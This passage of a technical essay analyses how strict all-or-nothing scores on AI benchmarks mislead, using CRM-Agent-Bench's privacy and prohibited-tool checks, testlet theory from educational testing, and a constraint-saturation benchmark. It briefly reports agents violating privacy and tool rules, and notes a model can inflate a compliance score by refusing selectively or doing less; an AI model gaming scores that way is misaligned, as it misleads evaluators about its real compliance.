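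A larger discrepancy appears in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), which gave 70 management consulting tasks to three AI research agents and checked each response against about 15 task-specific yes-or-no criteria. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agent met all the criteria on 14.3% of the tasks. Taking the 15th root of that figure gives an estimated pass rate of about 88% per criterion, but the agent's actual average was 58.2%. If it passed or failed each criterion independently, an agent with that average would give a perfect response only about three times in 10,000. Perfect responses were far more common than that because the agent tended to do either very well or very badly.

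Asthana and colleagues compare this 14.3% with the best result on another benchmark, APEX-Agents, where a model met all the criteria on 24.0% of tasks. Those tasks have only about four criteria each. The Gemini agent's average share of criteria met was 58.2%, higher than the best score of 53.9% on APEX-Agents. The two strict scores can't be used to compare the benchmarks' difficulty, and even the averages don't establish which is harder, because the tasks and graders differ too.

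### Norms that rarely apply

So far, every norm has applied to every response. Now take a norm with exposure $w$ and pass rate $p$. The responses that violate it make up a share $w(1-p)$ of all responses, and every one of them fails. This share can't exceed the total share of failures, so $w(1-p) \le 1-S$, and therefore

$$p \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-S}{w}.$$

When $w=1$, this is the earlier guarantee that $p \ge S$. The guarantee weakens quickly as the exposure falls. With a strict score of 90% and an exposure of 5%, the lower bound is $1-0.10/0.05=-1$, which guarantees nothing. Out of 1,000 responses, 100 fail and the norm applies to 50. All 50 could be among the 100 failures, so a model could violate the norm at every opportunity and still score 90%.

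The strict score must exceed $1-w$ to guarantee anything about a norm with exposure $w$. If the exposure is 5%, the score must exceed 95%, and it must reach 99.5% to guarantee a pass rate of 90% on that norm. This matters for safety because some safety norms rarely apply, perhaps including the shop's ban on disclosing other customers' data.

### CRM-Agent-Bench

Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) published enough detail in *CRM-Agent-Bench* to apply this bound to a real benchmark. The researchers, who work at the customer-management software company Salesforce, tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in nine areas of business, including retail, travel and payments. In each task, an AI agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to look up or change records.

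Each task has a list of checks, which Banerjee and colleagues call its contract. The checks can cover the tools the agent must use, the details it enters, the order of its actions, what it tells the customer and the final state of the records. Some tasks also have negative checks, which test whether the agent used a prohibited tool, entered another party's identifying details or changed protected records. An attempt to use a prohibited tool counts as a violation even if the software blocks it. A language model judges what the agent says to the customer, and programs judge everything else.

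An agent passes a task only if it passes every check. One agent charged a customer twice for a $15.50 purchase. Its reply was fine, and it passed the checks on its actions and their order, but it failed the task because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. Judging the reply alone would have raised the success rate by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points for the four systems on which Banerjee and colleagues made the comparison.

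Strict scores ranged from 64.32% to 83.60%. The best system, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 464 tasks and failed 91. The table gives the lowest pass rate that this score allows on each type of negative check.

| Negative check | Tasks | Exposure | Lowest pass rate consistent with 83.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any negative check | 165 | 29.7% | 44.8% |
| No prohibited tool | 107 | 19.3% | 15.0% |
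| No change to protected records | 45 | 8.1% | 0% |
| No use of another party's details | 31 | 5.6% | 0% |

The best strict score in the benchmark therefore guarantees nothing about whether the agent uses other people's details, the norm closest to the shop's privacy rule. Gemini did much better than the table's minimum, passing all the negative checks on 152 of the 165 tasks that had them (92.1%). But readers know this only because Banerjee and colleagues reported it separately.

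All 16 systems together made 2,640 attempts at policy-constrained tasks, which are the tasks with negative checks. The agents passed all the negative checks in 2,408 attempts (91.2%) but met the whole contract in only 1,764 (66.8%). In 644 of the 876 failed attempts, the agent did nothing prohibited but failed some other requirement. Anyone who read 66.8% as the rate of policy compliance would greatly overestimate how often the agents broke the rules.

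On the 390 tasks without negative checks, the average success rate was 82.1%. The agents violated a negative check in 232 attempts on the policy-constrained tasks. Even if all of these attempts had been otherwise perfect, the success rate on those tasks without the negative checks would have risen only to 75.6%, so the rest of the gap must come from the tasks being harder in other ways.

Strict scores also ranked systems very differently from their record on negative checks. The last two columns below cover the 165 policy-constrained tasks.

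| System | Overall rank | Strict score | Tasks with a negative-check violation | Full contract met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 83.60% | 13 | 120 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 12 | 78.74% | 10 | 115 |
| Nemotron Super 3 120B | 14 | 65.59% | 8 | 98 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | Joint 15 | 64.32% | 25 | 89 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Joint 15 | 64.32% | 25 | 83 |

Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best compliance with negative checks, at 95.2%, but ranked 14th overall. It passed only seven more tasks than the two systems below it, but they had about three times as many tasks with violations, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead on negative checks over Gemini, the top system, was only five tasks in a single run, so it may not be any safer than Gemini.

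Its good record may also come partly from doing less. It made the fewest tool calls, about two per task, and most often failed to take the actions a task required. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a prohibited action can be missing because the model declined to take it, because the model failed to act, or because the surrounding software never offered the tool. Rhodes and Singer (2026) note a similar problem in *BMMS*, which scores compliance with one obligation at a time. The score leaves out questions that a model declines to answer, so a model can raise it by refusing selectively.

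Systems with equal strict scores can also have different strengths. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B and GPT-4.1 Nano both passed 357 of the 555 tasks, but GPT-4.1 Nano did better in retail (81.1% against 73.7%) and worse in customer support (32.0% against 41.6%). The strict score wouldn't help a business choose between them for customer support. In this case the negative checks wouldn't either, because each system had violations on 25 tasks.

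Even a single system can get the same score twice by passing different tasks. Banerjee and colleagues ran the benchmark three times, and Gemini passed 480 tasks in both the second and third runs. Between those two runs, 15 tasks went from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass.

### Sole-cause failures

An evaluator who has the individual verdicts can ask which norm is responsible for each failure. The answer is straightforward when a response violates exactly one norm, because it would have passed without that violation. If $x_{ij}$ is again the 1 or 0 for response $i$ under norm $j$, the share of responses that fail solely because of norm $j$ is

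$$u_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-x_{ij})\prod_{k\ne j}x_{ik}.$$

The strict score would rise by exactly this amount if the evaluator dropped norm $j$. In the shop's table, the word limit is the sole cause of two failures, the privacy norm is the sole cause of two, and the case-number rule is the sole cause of one. The remaining failed response breaks both the word limit and the case-number rule, so it has no sole cause. Dropping the word limit would raise the shop's strict score from 40% to 60%.

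The three models with a strict score of 80% differ in how often a single norm is the sole cause of a failed response. When failures are independent, about 91% of failed responses have a sole cause, spread evenly over the five norms. With one weak norm, that norm is the sole cause of every failure. When the norms always fail together, no failure has a sole cause, so dropping any one norm would leave the score unchanged.

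Asthana and colleagues applied the idea to their 210 consulting responses, though a response could be acceptable without meeting every criterion. Each response had a set of yes-or-no criteria to meet, and former consultants also rated it from 0 to 3 on five qualities, including data accuracy and soundness of analysis. A response was acceptable if it met at least 80% of the yes-or-no criteria, had no rating of 0 and had an average rating of at least 2.5. Asthana and colleagues counted a sole-cause failure when a response met the 80% threshold and exactly one of its five ratings was below 2.

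Of the 210 responses, 59 met the 80% threshold. Of those 59, 42 had no rating below 2, 12 had exactly one, and five had more than one. Among the 12 with a single low rating, five were rated low on how precisely the agent carried out the requested operations, four on data integrity, and three on format. Analytical rigour and relevance were never the only low rating.

Asthana and colleagues' definition doesn't support their conclusion that the rule would have accepted the 12 responses without the three qualities responsible. Of the 42 responses with no rating below 2, the rule rejected 13 because their average was below 2.5. Some of the 12 could have failed for the same reason with the low rating removed, since four remaining ratings of 2 would average only 2. When a rule uses an average, the only reliable way to find sole causes is to recalculate the decision without each component in turn.

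Analytical rigour has a sole-cause count of zero even though about 37% of all responses were rated below 2 for it, because every one of those responses also fell short on another quality. Twelve cases are far too few to rank the other three qualities. Sole-cause counts are most useful alongside norm pass rates, which also reflect violations that occur together.

Some evaluations instead give each failed task a single label, even when it failed several checks. In one analysis, Banerjee and colleagues go through the types of check in a fixed order, starting with required actions, and label the task with the first type it failed. Missing or wrong actions are the largest category for every system. But if an agent both omits a required action and uses a prohibited tool, only the omission appears in this breakdown. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B and GPT-4.1 Nano each violated negative checks, which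 cover prohibited behaviour, in 25 tasks, yet no system has more than 15 failures with that label. So for each of these two systems, at least ten tasks with prohibited behaviour appear under another label.

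## What does testing theory say about items that share one prompt?

A strict score depends heavily on whether violations fall in the same responses or in different ones. Educational testers have studied a similar problem for decades, because a student's answers to several questions on one reading passage also tend to be right or wrong together. They have worked out why this happens, how to detect it and how much it reduces the information a test provides.

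### Local independence

Most item response models, including the one that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted to safety benchmarks, assume local independence. Wainer, Bradlow and Wang, in *Testlet Response Theory and Its Applications*, define it in terms of information: once a tester knows a student's ability and the characteristics of an item, the student's results on other items don't help to predict the result on that one. If $x_1, \dots, x_K$ are a student's results on $K$ items and $\theta$ is the student's ability, then

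$$P(x_1, \dots, x_K \mid \theta) = \prod_{j=1}^{K} P(x_j \mid \theta).$$

Local independence requires only that results be unrelated among students of equal ability. Suppose half of a class has a 90% chance of getting each of two questions right, the other half has a 50% chance, and the two results are unrelated within each half. Local independence holds, but 53% of the whole class gets both right, more than the 49% expected from two independent questions with a 70% pass rate, because the stronger students tend to do well on both.

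Questions about one reading passage break this assumption. A student who knows a lot about whales will do better on all five questions about a whale passage than other students who read equally well. Li (2009), in *An Information Correction Method for Testlet-Based Test Analysis*, lists other causes that the psychometrician Wendy Yen identified, including questions that build on the previous answer, fatigue, lack of time and the person who marks the answers.

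Constraints on one response have similar problems. If the online shop's model mistakes Mr Reyes's entry in the courier's log for the customer's own, it may give the wrong delivery date and disclose his address, so one error violates two constraints. A response that stops too early will lack the case number and anything else that belongs at the end. The same judge usually checks every constraint, so one misreading can affect several verdicts. When one model's violations cluster in certain responses, the cause has to lie in the prompts, the responses or the judging rather than in differences in ability, because the model is the same throughout.

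Dependence can also be negative, meaning that doing better than expected on one item goes with doing worse than expected on another. For example, a reply that explains a delay in detail may exceed the word limit, while a very short one may keep to the limit but omit the new date.

### How testlets arose

Testers ask several questions about each passage because asking only one would waste most of the effort of reading it. But each additional question adds less. Wainer, Bradlow and Wang (2007) point out in *What's a Testlet and Why Do We Need Them?* that anyone who writes questions about a 250-word passage soon finds it hard to ask about something new.

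*Item Clusters and Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Wainer and Kiely, 1987) introduced the name "testlet". In an adaptive test, a computer chooses each question based on the student's earlier answers. Students therefore get different tests, and nobody can check all of them in advance for questions that give away the answers to others. For example, a question that mentions "carbon dioxide (CO2)" makes a later one about the gas's chemical symbol much easier. Wainer and Kiely proposed building tests from testlets, which are fixed groups of items that experts can review as a whole.

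Avoiding shared passages can change what a test measures, as happened with the US military's entrance test. The paper version had passages of about 300 words with five questions each. To keep the questions independent, the developers of the computer version cut the passages to about 120 words and asked one question about each. Scores on the old and new comprehension sections correlated at only 0.38, compared with a median of 0.72 for the other sections. The new section depended more on vocabulary and less on understanding a text.

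Testing language models on one constraint at a time would cost about the same. The results would be easier to analyse, but they wouldn't show how well a model handles several constraints together. In tests by Liu and colleagues, models failed far more often when a query combined several policies.

In 1988, Paul Rosenbaum proved a theorem about item bundles. Even if the items within a bundle depend on each other, a single ability may still be enough to explain how results on different bundles are related. A tester can then keep a one-ability model by treating each bundle, rather than each item, as the unit. For a benchmark, this is a good argument for treating the response as the unit. It doesn't justify all-or-nothing scoring, since the share of constraints satisfied is also a score for the whole response.

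Rosenbaum also distinguished dependence caused by a test's format from dependence caused by the test measuring several abilities. An evaluator with results from many models can tell the two kinds apart by comparing prompts. If models that do unusually well on one formatting constraint also do unusually well on formatting constraints in other prompts, formatting is probably a separate ability. If the association appears only between constraints in the same prompt, it more likely comes from the shared prompt or response.

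### Reliability

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between test-takers rather than chance. It equals the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions. In *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests*, Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991) recalculated the reliability of two reading comprehension tests with four testlets each and concluded that the traditional estimates, which ignored the testlets, were substantially too high.

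An invented example shows why. Suppose a test has 20 questions, five on each of four passages. Results on two questions have a correlation of 0.4 if the questions share a passage and 0.2 if they don't. A common estimate of reliability is coefficient alpha, which for a test with $k$ parts is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\text{sum of the variances of the parts}}{\text{variance of the total score}}\right).$$

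If each question has a variance of 1, the total score has a variance of 112. Treating the 20 questions as the parts gives $\alpha = \frac{20}{19}(1-\frac{20}{112})$, or 0.86. Treating the four passages as the parts, each with a variance of 13, gives $\alpha = \frac{4}{3}(1-\frac{52}{112})$, or 0.71. The lower figure is right if the tester wants to know how students would do on other passages, because scores on a second version with four new passages would correlate at 0.71 with scores on the first. The higher figure counts all the agreement among answers about the same passage as evidence of reading ability, although some of it comes from the passage.

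The difference isn't always this large. Wainer and Lukhele (1997), in *How Reliable is the TOEFL Test?*, studied four versions of this test of English as a foreign language. Accounting for dependence between items changed the estimated reliability of the whole test very little, but it changed the estimates for individual sections more.

Test makers sometimes accept lower reliability for more realistic tasks. Wainer and Thissen (1998) discuss this trade-off in *How Is Reliability Related to the Quality of Test Scores?*, using the SAT, a US college entrance test that began putting much more weight on reading passages in 1994. Benchmarks with many constraints per prompt make a similar trade-off, since real users often want several things at once.

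### The testlet model

Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, added one term to the usual item response equation. In its logistic form, their model is

$$P(x_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j\left(\theta_i-b_j+\gamma_{i\,d(j)}\right)}}, \qquad \gamma_{i\,d(j)} \sim N\big(0,\,\sigma^2_{d(j)}\big).$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is 1 if test-taker $i$ gets item $j$ right, and $\theta_i$, $b_j$ and $a_j$ are again ability, difficulty and discrimination. The new term $\gamma_{i\,d(j)}$ is the testlet effect, where $d(j)$ is the testlet containing item $j$. It represents how much better or worse the test-taker does on that testlet than ability and difficulty alone would predict. All items in the testlet share the same $\gamma$, so their results depend on each other.

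The model treats $\gamma$ as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2_{d(j)}$. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm* that the items are locally independent if the variance is zero, and that their dependence grows with the variance.

If five items have $a_j=1$ and a difficulty equal to the test-taker's ability, the chance of passing each one is 50% without a testlet effect. Suppose for simplicity that $\gamma$ is either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, instead of following a normal distribution. The chance of passing each item is then 73% when $\gamma=+1$ and 27% when $\gamma=-1$, which still averages 50%. But the strict score, which is the chance of passing all five, more than triples from 3.1% to 10.5%, and nearly all of the 10.5% comes from the case where $\gamma=+1$.

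On a benchmark, $i$ is a language model, $j$ is a constraint and $d(j)$ is the prompt that contains it. If a prompt is hard for every model, its constraints have high difficulties $b_j$. The testlet effect covers only what is specific to one model on one prompt, such as an error in interpreting the prompt that other models don't make.

Ignoring the effect makes a test look more precise than it is, because the standard errors, which measure how far estimates of ability typically stray by chance, come out too small. Bradlow and colleagues found that the size of this error depends on how much the testlet effects vary and how the test is divided into testlets. They warn that an adaptive test that stops once the standard error seems small enough may end too early. Earlier studies that Li reviews also found errors in the estimated difficulty and discrimination of items, and these errors grew with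 the length of the testlets and the strength of the effect.

Even small or moderate testlet effects can distort results. Eckes found effects of this size in the listening section of TestDaF, an exam in German as a foreign language. *Assessing Second Language Listening Over the Past Twenty Years*, a review, reports that Eckes compared the testlet model with two simpler approaches, one that treated all the items as independent and one that combined each testlet into a single item with several possible scores. Both simpler approaches gave inaccurate estimates of reliability and of the test-takers' ability. Strict scoring is cruder than the second approach because it reduces the whole group of items to a pass or a fail.

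### Yen's Q3

The most widely used check for local dependence is Q3, which Yen introduced in 1984. It starts from the residual, the difference between a test-taker's result on an item and the probability that the model predicted:

$$r_{ij} = x_{ij}-P(x_{ij}=1\mid\theta_i), \qquad Q_{3,jk} = \operatorname{corr}_i\,(r_{ij},\,r_{ik}).$$

A test-taker with a 70% predicted chance of passing an item has a residual of 0.3 after a pass and −0.7 after a fail. Q3 is the correlation, across all test-takers, between the residuals on items $j$ and $k$. If it is clearly positive, test-takers who do better than expected on one item also tend to do better than expected on the other.

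Q3 is negative on average even without any dependence between items. The estimate of ability uses the same answers, so an unexpectedly good result on one item has to be balanced by worse ones elsewhere. Li gives the expected value as about $-1/(n-1)$ for a test with $n$ items, which is −0.05 for 20 items and −0.33 for four. A threshold that works for a long exam could therefore miss considerable dependence in a test with four constraints.

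Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, found that researchers used Q3 thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7, most commonly 0.2, and often gave no reason. They simulated tests without local dependence, using 204 combinations of test length, sample size and other features, and recorded the largest Q3 that arose by chance. It was higher in small samples and varied with the number of items, so no single threshold suited every test. They recommend running such simulations for the test in question and comparing the largest Q3 with the average Q3 instead of with zero.

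Sample size is a serious problem for benchmarks, where the test-takers are models. By Yen's approximation, chance alone gives Q3 a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N-3}$ with $N$ test-takers. This is 0.03 for 1,000 students but 0.28 for the 16 systems that Banerjee and colleagues tested, so a Q3 of 0.2 between two constraints could easily be chance with that few systems. With 192 models, the largest number in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the standard deviation is a more useful 0.07.

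Because norms recur across prompts, an evaluator can work around the shortage of models by calculating how one model's results on two norms correlate across 1,000 prompts. This is about as precise as a correlation over 1,000 students. However, it also reflects differences in difficulty between prompts, since a confusing prompt makes both norms harder to satisfy. Results from other models on the same prompts would help to separate the effect of prompt difficulty from the relationship between the norms.

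### Responses that fail everything

Suppose four constraints apply to every response and each has a pass rate of 80%. If violations are independent, the strict score is $0.8^4$, or 41%. Now suppose that 10% of responses fail all four constraints, perhaps because the model misunderstood the prompt, and that violations in the other 90% are independent. To keep the overall pass rates at 80%, each constraint has to hold in $0.8/0.9$, or 88.9%, of those other responses. The strict score is then

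$$0.9\times\left(\frac{0.8}{0.9}\right)^4 \approx 0.56.$$

The strict score has risen by 15 percentage points, although the model satisfies each constraint exactly as often as before.

| Constraints violated | Independent violations | 10% of responses fail everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 56.2% |
| One | 41.0% | 28.1% |
| Two | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Three | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Four | 0.2% | 10.0% |

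An evaluator who has the individual verdicts can detect this pattern by counting violations per response. Very few responses violate three constraints, while one in ten violates all four, so those violations probably have a common cause.

The testlet model would describe this case poorly. It would need a very large negative $\gamma$ for one response in ten and no effect for the rest, but a normal distribution spreads the effects symmetrically around zero. Counting violations is a useful step before fitting any model.

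### The design effect

Dependence also makes a per-constraint score less precise than the number of checks suggests. Suppose an evaluator checks 100 responses against ten constraints each, which makes 1,000 checks, and any two checks on the same response have a correlation of $\rho=0.1$. If one check has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of the $m$ checks on one response has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

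The first factor is the variance that $m$ independent checks would have. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which survey researchers use when they sample people in groups, such as households. Li uses a design effect to correct the standard errors of tests with testlets.

With ten checks per response, the design effect is $1+9\times0.1=1.9$, so the 1,000 checks carry as much information as about 526 independent ones. If the per-constraint score is 80%, the 95% margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for 1,000 independent checks. In the example where 10% of responses fail everything, the correlation between constraints is 0.44. With four constraints per response, the design effect is then 2.33, and 1,000 checks carry as much information as about 429 independent ones.

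Adding more constraints to each prompt helps less and less, much as a test writer eventually runs out of new things to ask about one reading passage. With 100 responses and a correlation of 0.1, doubling the constraints per response from 10 to 20 raises the equivalent number of independent checks from 526 to only 690. Doubling the responses instead raises it to 1,053. At this correlation, 100 responses can never be worth more than 1,000 independent checks, however many constraints the evaluator adds.

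The design effect for checks within a response doesn't apply to norm pass rates or strict scores, because each response contributes at most one result to them. Their precision depends on the number of responses. With 100 responses, a norm pass rate of 80% has a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points if the norm applies to every response, and more if it doesn't. To measure compliance with one norm, such as privacy, more precisely, an evaluator needs more responses to which it applies, not more constraints per response.

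### Few models and many prompts

The testlet model is hard to apply to most benchmarks because they test few systems on many tasks, whereas a reading test may give four passages to thousands of students. The study by Banerjee and colleagues, for example, has 16 systems and 555 tasks. Fox, Wenzel and Klotzke point out in *The Bayesian Covariance Structure Model for Testlets* that the model needs enough items per testlet to estimate the testlet effects and enough individuals to estimate their variance. Sixteen systems are far too few to estimate a separate variance for each of 555 tasks. An evaluator could assume that all tasks have the same variance, but this would hide the tasks in which one misunderstanding causes failure on every other item.

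Fox and colleagues also note that the standard model allows only for positive dependence. That restriction is reasonable for reading passages, where background knowledge helps with every question, but less so for constraints that compete with each other, such as a word limit and a request for detail.

A student answers five questions about a passage separately, but a language model writes one response, which a judge then checks against each constraint. A closer parallel is a free-response test in which markers score several aspects of the same text. *A Motivational-Developmental Free Response Assessment Through a Bifactor Lens* notes that this format can also break local independence. Dependence may well be stronger between constraints than between questions on a passage, because a single sentence can violate several constraints.

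A language model can attempt the same prompt many times without remembering its earlier attempts, while a student can read a passage for the first time only once. In the example with a strict score of 56%, the model might always misunderstand one prompt in ten, or it might have a 10% chance of failing every constraint on any prompt. Evaluators can tell these cases apart by running each prompt several times, but not from a single run. If the same prompts always fail, estimating how common such prompts are requires new prompts rather than more runs of the old ones.

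## Do language models fail constraints independently?

Whether a model satisfies one constraint in a prompt is usually only weakly related to whether it satisfies another. But these weak relationships add up when a strict score combines many constraints, so models satisfy all of them several times more often than they would if failures were independent. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports the largest set of measurements and concludes that failures are nearly independent. The published figures support that conclusion for most pairs of constraints but not for whole responses.

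### Constraint Saturation Evaluation

In Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, a model writes a short text under one to 12 constraints at once, drawn from 36 types. A program checks each constraint. One prompt requires an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Fifteen models answered 4,527 prompts, which produced 369,753 checks. Vasileva made 444 of the prompts impossible on purpose, to see which constraints models would give up. The scores below exclude these prompts.

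The per-constraint score falls slowly as constraints are added. With $k$ constraints in the prompt, it is close to

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1},$$

so each extra constraint costs about 8% of the previous rate. Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the scores for nine to 12 with an average error of only 0.2 percentage points.

The strict score falls much faster, roughly as $e^{-0.376k}$, so each extra constraint cuts it by nearly a third. It is 70.7% with one constraint, 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with 12. At eight constraints, models still satisfy 40.7% of the individual constraints. The strict score drops below 50% by three constraints for 12 of the 15 models. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, stays at or above 50% up to six.

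To find out whether failures are related, Vasileva calculated the correlation between the results on two constraint types, $j$ and $k$, in prompts that contained both:

$$\varphi_{jk} = \frac{p_{jk}-p_j\,p_k}{\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)\,p_k(1-p_k)}},$$

where $p_j$ and $p_k$ are the two pass rates and $p_{jk}$ is the share of responses that satisfy both. It is zero if the results are independent. Vasileva calculated it separately for each model, compared only prompts with the same number of constraints, and then took the median over the models. The average over 601 pairs of types was 0.067, and 54% of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero.

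The few strong correlations are between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. An acrostic (a text whose sentences begin with the letters of a given word) needs a fixed number of sentences, so a response with one sentence too many fails both the acrostic constraint and the rule that sets the sentence count. Results on these two constraints correlate at 0.50. The correlation is 0.52 between including a table and including a bullet list, and 0.49 between two rules about the numbers in a text. Vasileva grouped the constraints by the feature they depend on, such as sentence count or numbers, and found that the average size of the correlation was 0.113 within groups and 0.058 between them. Grouping by linguistic category, such as vocabulary or structure, made no significant difference.

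Only one pair had a correlation below −0.05, so satisfying one constraint rarely went with failing another. This is partly because Vasileva's program rejected combinations of constraints that contradicted each other, including about 82% of the possible sets of eight. The program removed only logical contradictions, so constraints could still have competed in milder ways, but they mostly didn't.

### Multiplying the pass rates

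If failures were independent and every constraint had the same 40.7% chance of success, the strict score at eight constraints would be $0.407^8$, or 0.08%. The actual score was 5.7%, about 75 times higher. Differences between models, differences between prompts, and local dependence can all contribute to the gap.

Differences between models are the easiest to remove. At eight constraints, GPT-5.5 satisfied 80.2% of the individual constraints and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12.1%. When rates differ this much, the average of their eighth powers is much higher than the eighth power of their average. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, three-quarters of which comes from GPT-5.5. This leaves a gap of about four percentage points, which must arise within models.

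The published figures also show that individual models do better than independence predicts. With six constraints, GPT-5.5 satisfied 85.8% of them, so independence would give it a strict score of $0.858^6$, or 40%, but it scored at least 50%. Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus also scored at least 50% with five constraints, where independence predicts 33%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so with three, where independence predicts 37%.

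Differences between prompts could explain some of this, because they raise a strict score by the same arithmetic as testlet effects. If a model has a 60% chance of satisfying each of eight constraints in half of the prompts and a 20% chance in the other half, its average rate is 40%, but its strict score is about 0.84%, nearly 13 times the $0.4^8$ predicted from the average rate. Prompts could differ in this way because some topics are more awkward than others, or because some forbidden letters are more common.

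If a benchmark draws the types of constraint at random, the fact that some prompts contain easier types can't explain the excess. Suppose a model always satisfies one type and never satisfies another. Every prompt with both fails, although the average pass rate of 50% would suggest a strict score of 25%. More generally, Maclaurin's inequality implies that the expected product of pass rates in a randomly drawn set can't exceed the corresponding power of their average. Independence would therefore predict a strict score of 1.5% or lower. The filter for contradictions complicates this a little, because it could make easy types appear together more often than they would by chance.

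Local dependence is the third possibility, and even an average correlation of 0.067 can matter when there are many constraints. For two constraints with pass rates of 41%, it raises the chance of satisfying both only from 16.8% to 18.4%. Eight constraints form 28 pairs, so the effect is larger. Suppose each response has its own pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution (the usual choice) that makes every pair correlate at 0.067. The chance of satisfying all eight then rises about sixfold, from 0.08% to 0.5%. Applied to all 15 models with their own pass rates, the same calculation raises the predicted strict score from 1.5% to about 2.7%.

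That is still only half of 5.7%. Models with much stronger correlations than the median Vasileva reports may account for part of the remainder. If three of 15 models often fail everything at once, the median barely changes, but the average strict score can rise considerably.

Vasileva let three models try each prompt five times and counted a success if any attempt satisfied every constraint. If every prompt were equally hard and attempts were independent, this would have raised the strict score by up to 51 to 54 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest actual gains were 22 to 24 points. The five responses nearly always differed in wording, so the models weren't just repeating themselves. Whether a response passes must therefore depend heavily on the prompt. We can't tell from this how much is due to the topic, a misunderstanding that recurs in every attempt, or a nearly impossible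 constraint, such as writing an exact number of characters.

Vasileva is right that most of the collapse comes from accumulating failures. The strict score at eight constraints is 5.7%, which is much closer to the 1.5% expected if failures were independent than to the 40.7% expected if every failed response violated all its constraints. But multiplying pass rates would still underestimate the strict score by a factor of nearly four.

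### The wrong baseline

Vasileva also compares strict scores with the scores expected if constraints failed independently, and reports an excess of 26.4 percentage points for prompts with one constraint. This can't be right, because with only one constraint the strict score and the pass rate are the same number, so the excess has to be zero.

The likely explanation is that the baseline used pass rates pooled over prompts with one to 12 constraints. Subtracting 26.4 points from the actual score of 70.7% leaves 44.3%, which is close to 45.5%, the average of the 15 models' pass rates over all constraint counts. To test this explanation, the table gives independence predictions calculated from each model's pass rate at the given number of constraints and from its pooled rate. The strict score at four constraints comes from Vasileva's fitted curve.

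| Constraints | Actual strict score | Predicted from rates at that count | Predicted from pooled rates | Excess reported by Vasileva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 45.5% | 26.4 points |
| 4 | About 22% | 15.8% | 7.6% | 14 points |
| 8 | 5.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 4 points |
| 12 | 1.4% | 0.004% | 0.5% | 1 point |

The actual scores exceed the pooled predictions by 25, 14, 4 and 1 points, almost exactly what Vasileva reports. If the predictions instead use the rates for each constraint count, the excess disappears at one constraint and is roughly halved at four.

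The pooled baseline also reverses the trend. The actual score is 1.4 times the correct prediction at four constraints, nearly four times at eight and several hundred times at 12. The last ratio is very imprecise because so few responses pass, but it is hard to reconcile with independence. Vasileva concludes that models approach independence as constraints accumulate because the reported excess shrinks to one point, but it is that small only because the actual and predicted scores are both close to zero.

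The shape of the curve is also evidence against independence. In Vasileva's data, the strict score falls by a factor of about four between four and eight constraints, and by about four again between eight and 12. If failures were independent, it would fall by a factor of about ten and then about 400, because the pass rate for each constraint also falls as constraints are added. Vasileva treats a steady exponential decline as what independence predicts, and *SWE-IF* makes the same inference for coding instructions, but that prediction holds only if the pass rate for each constraint stays constant.

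Another possible baseline is the pass rate on each constraint alone. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports such rates for GPT-4o. If we raise the single-constraint pass rates of Vasileva's models to the eighth power, the results average 15.1%. The actual 5.7% is much lower than this estimate, as if the constraints interfered with each other. However, the comparison combines two effects. Each constraint is harder to satisfy in a crowded prompt, which lowers the strict score, and failures tend to occur in the same responses, which raises it. To measure dependence, an evaluator has to use pass rates from prompts with the same number of constraints.

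### When one fault fails everything

Some models in Vasileva's results have strict scores surprisingly close to their per-constraint scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks 11th of 15 on the per-constraint score, at 42.1%, but third on the strict score, at 39.4%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 22.4% on both. At the other extreme, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scores 46.4% on the per-constraint score but only 12.4% on the strict score.

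Vasileva attributes the small gaps to how the scoring program extracts answers. Each model has to put its final answer between two tags, and the program checks only the text between them. If the tags are missing, it checks the whole response, including any reasoning before the answer. A few paragraphs of notes will spoil the word count, the sentence count and the alphabetical order of sentences all at once. Twelve of the 15 models used the tags at least 90% of the time, but DeepSeek used them in only 73% of its responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and Gemini in 47%. (In one appendix, 47% is instead the share of Gemini's responses without usable tags.)

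Suppose, for example, that a model uses the tags in 47% of its responses, and in those responses it satisfies each of four constraints 95% of the time, independently. In all other responses, it fails every constraint. Its per-constraint score is $0.47\times0.95$, or 45%, and its strict score is $0.47\times0.95^4$, or 38%. The two scores are close because most failures have the same cause, the missing tags, and not because the model is especially good at satisfying several constraints at once.

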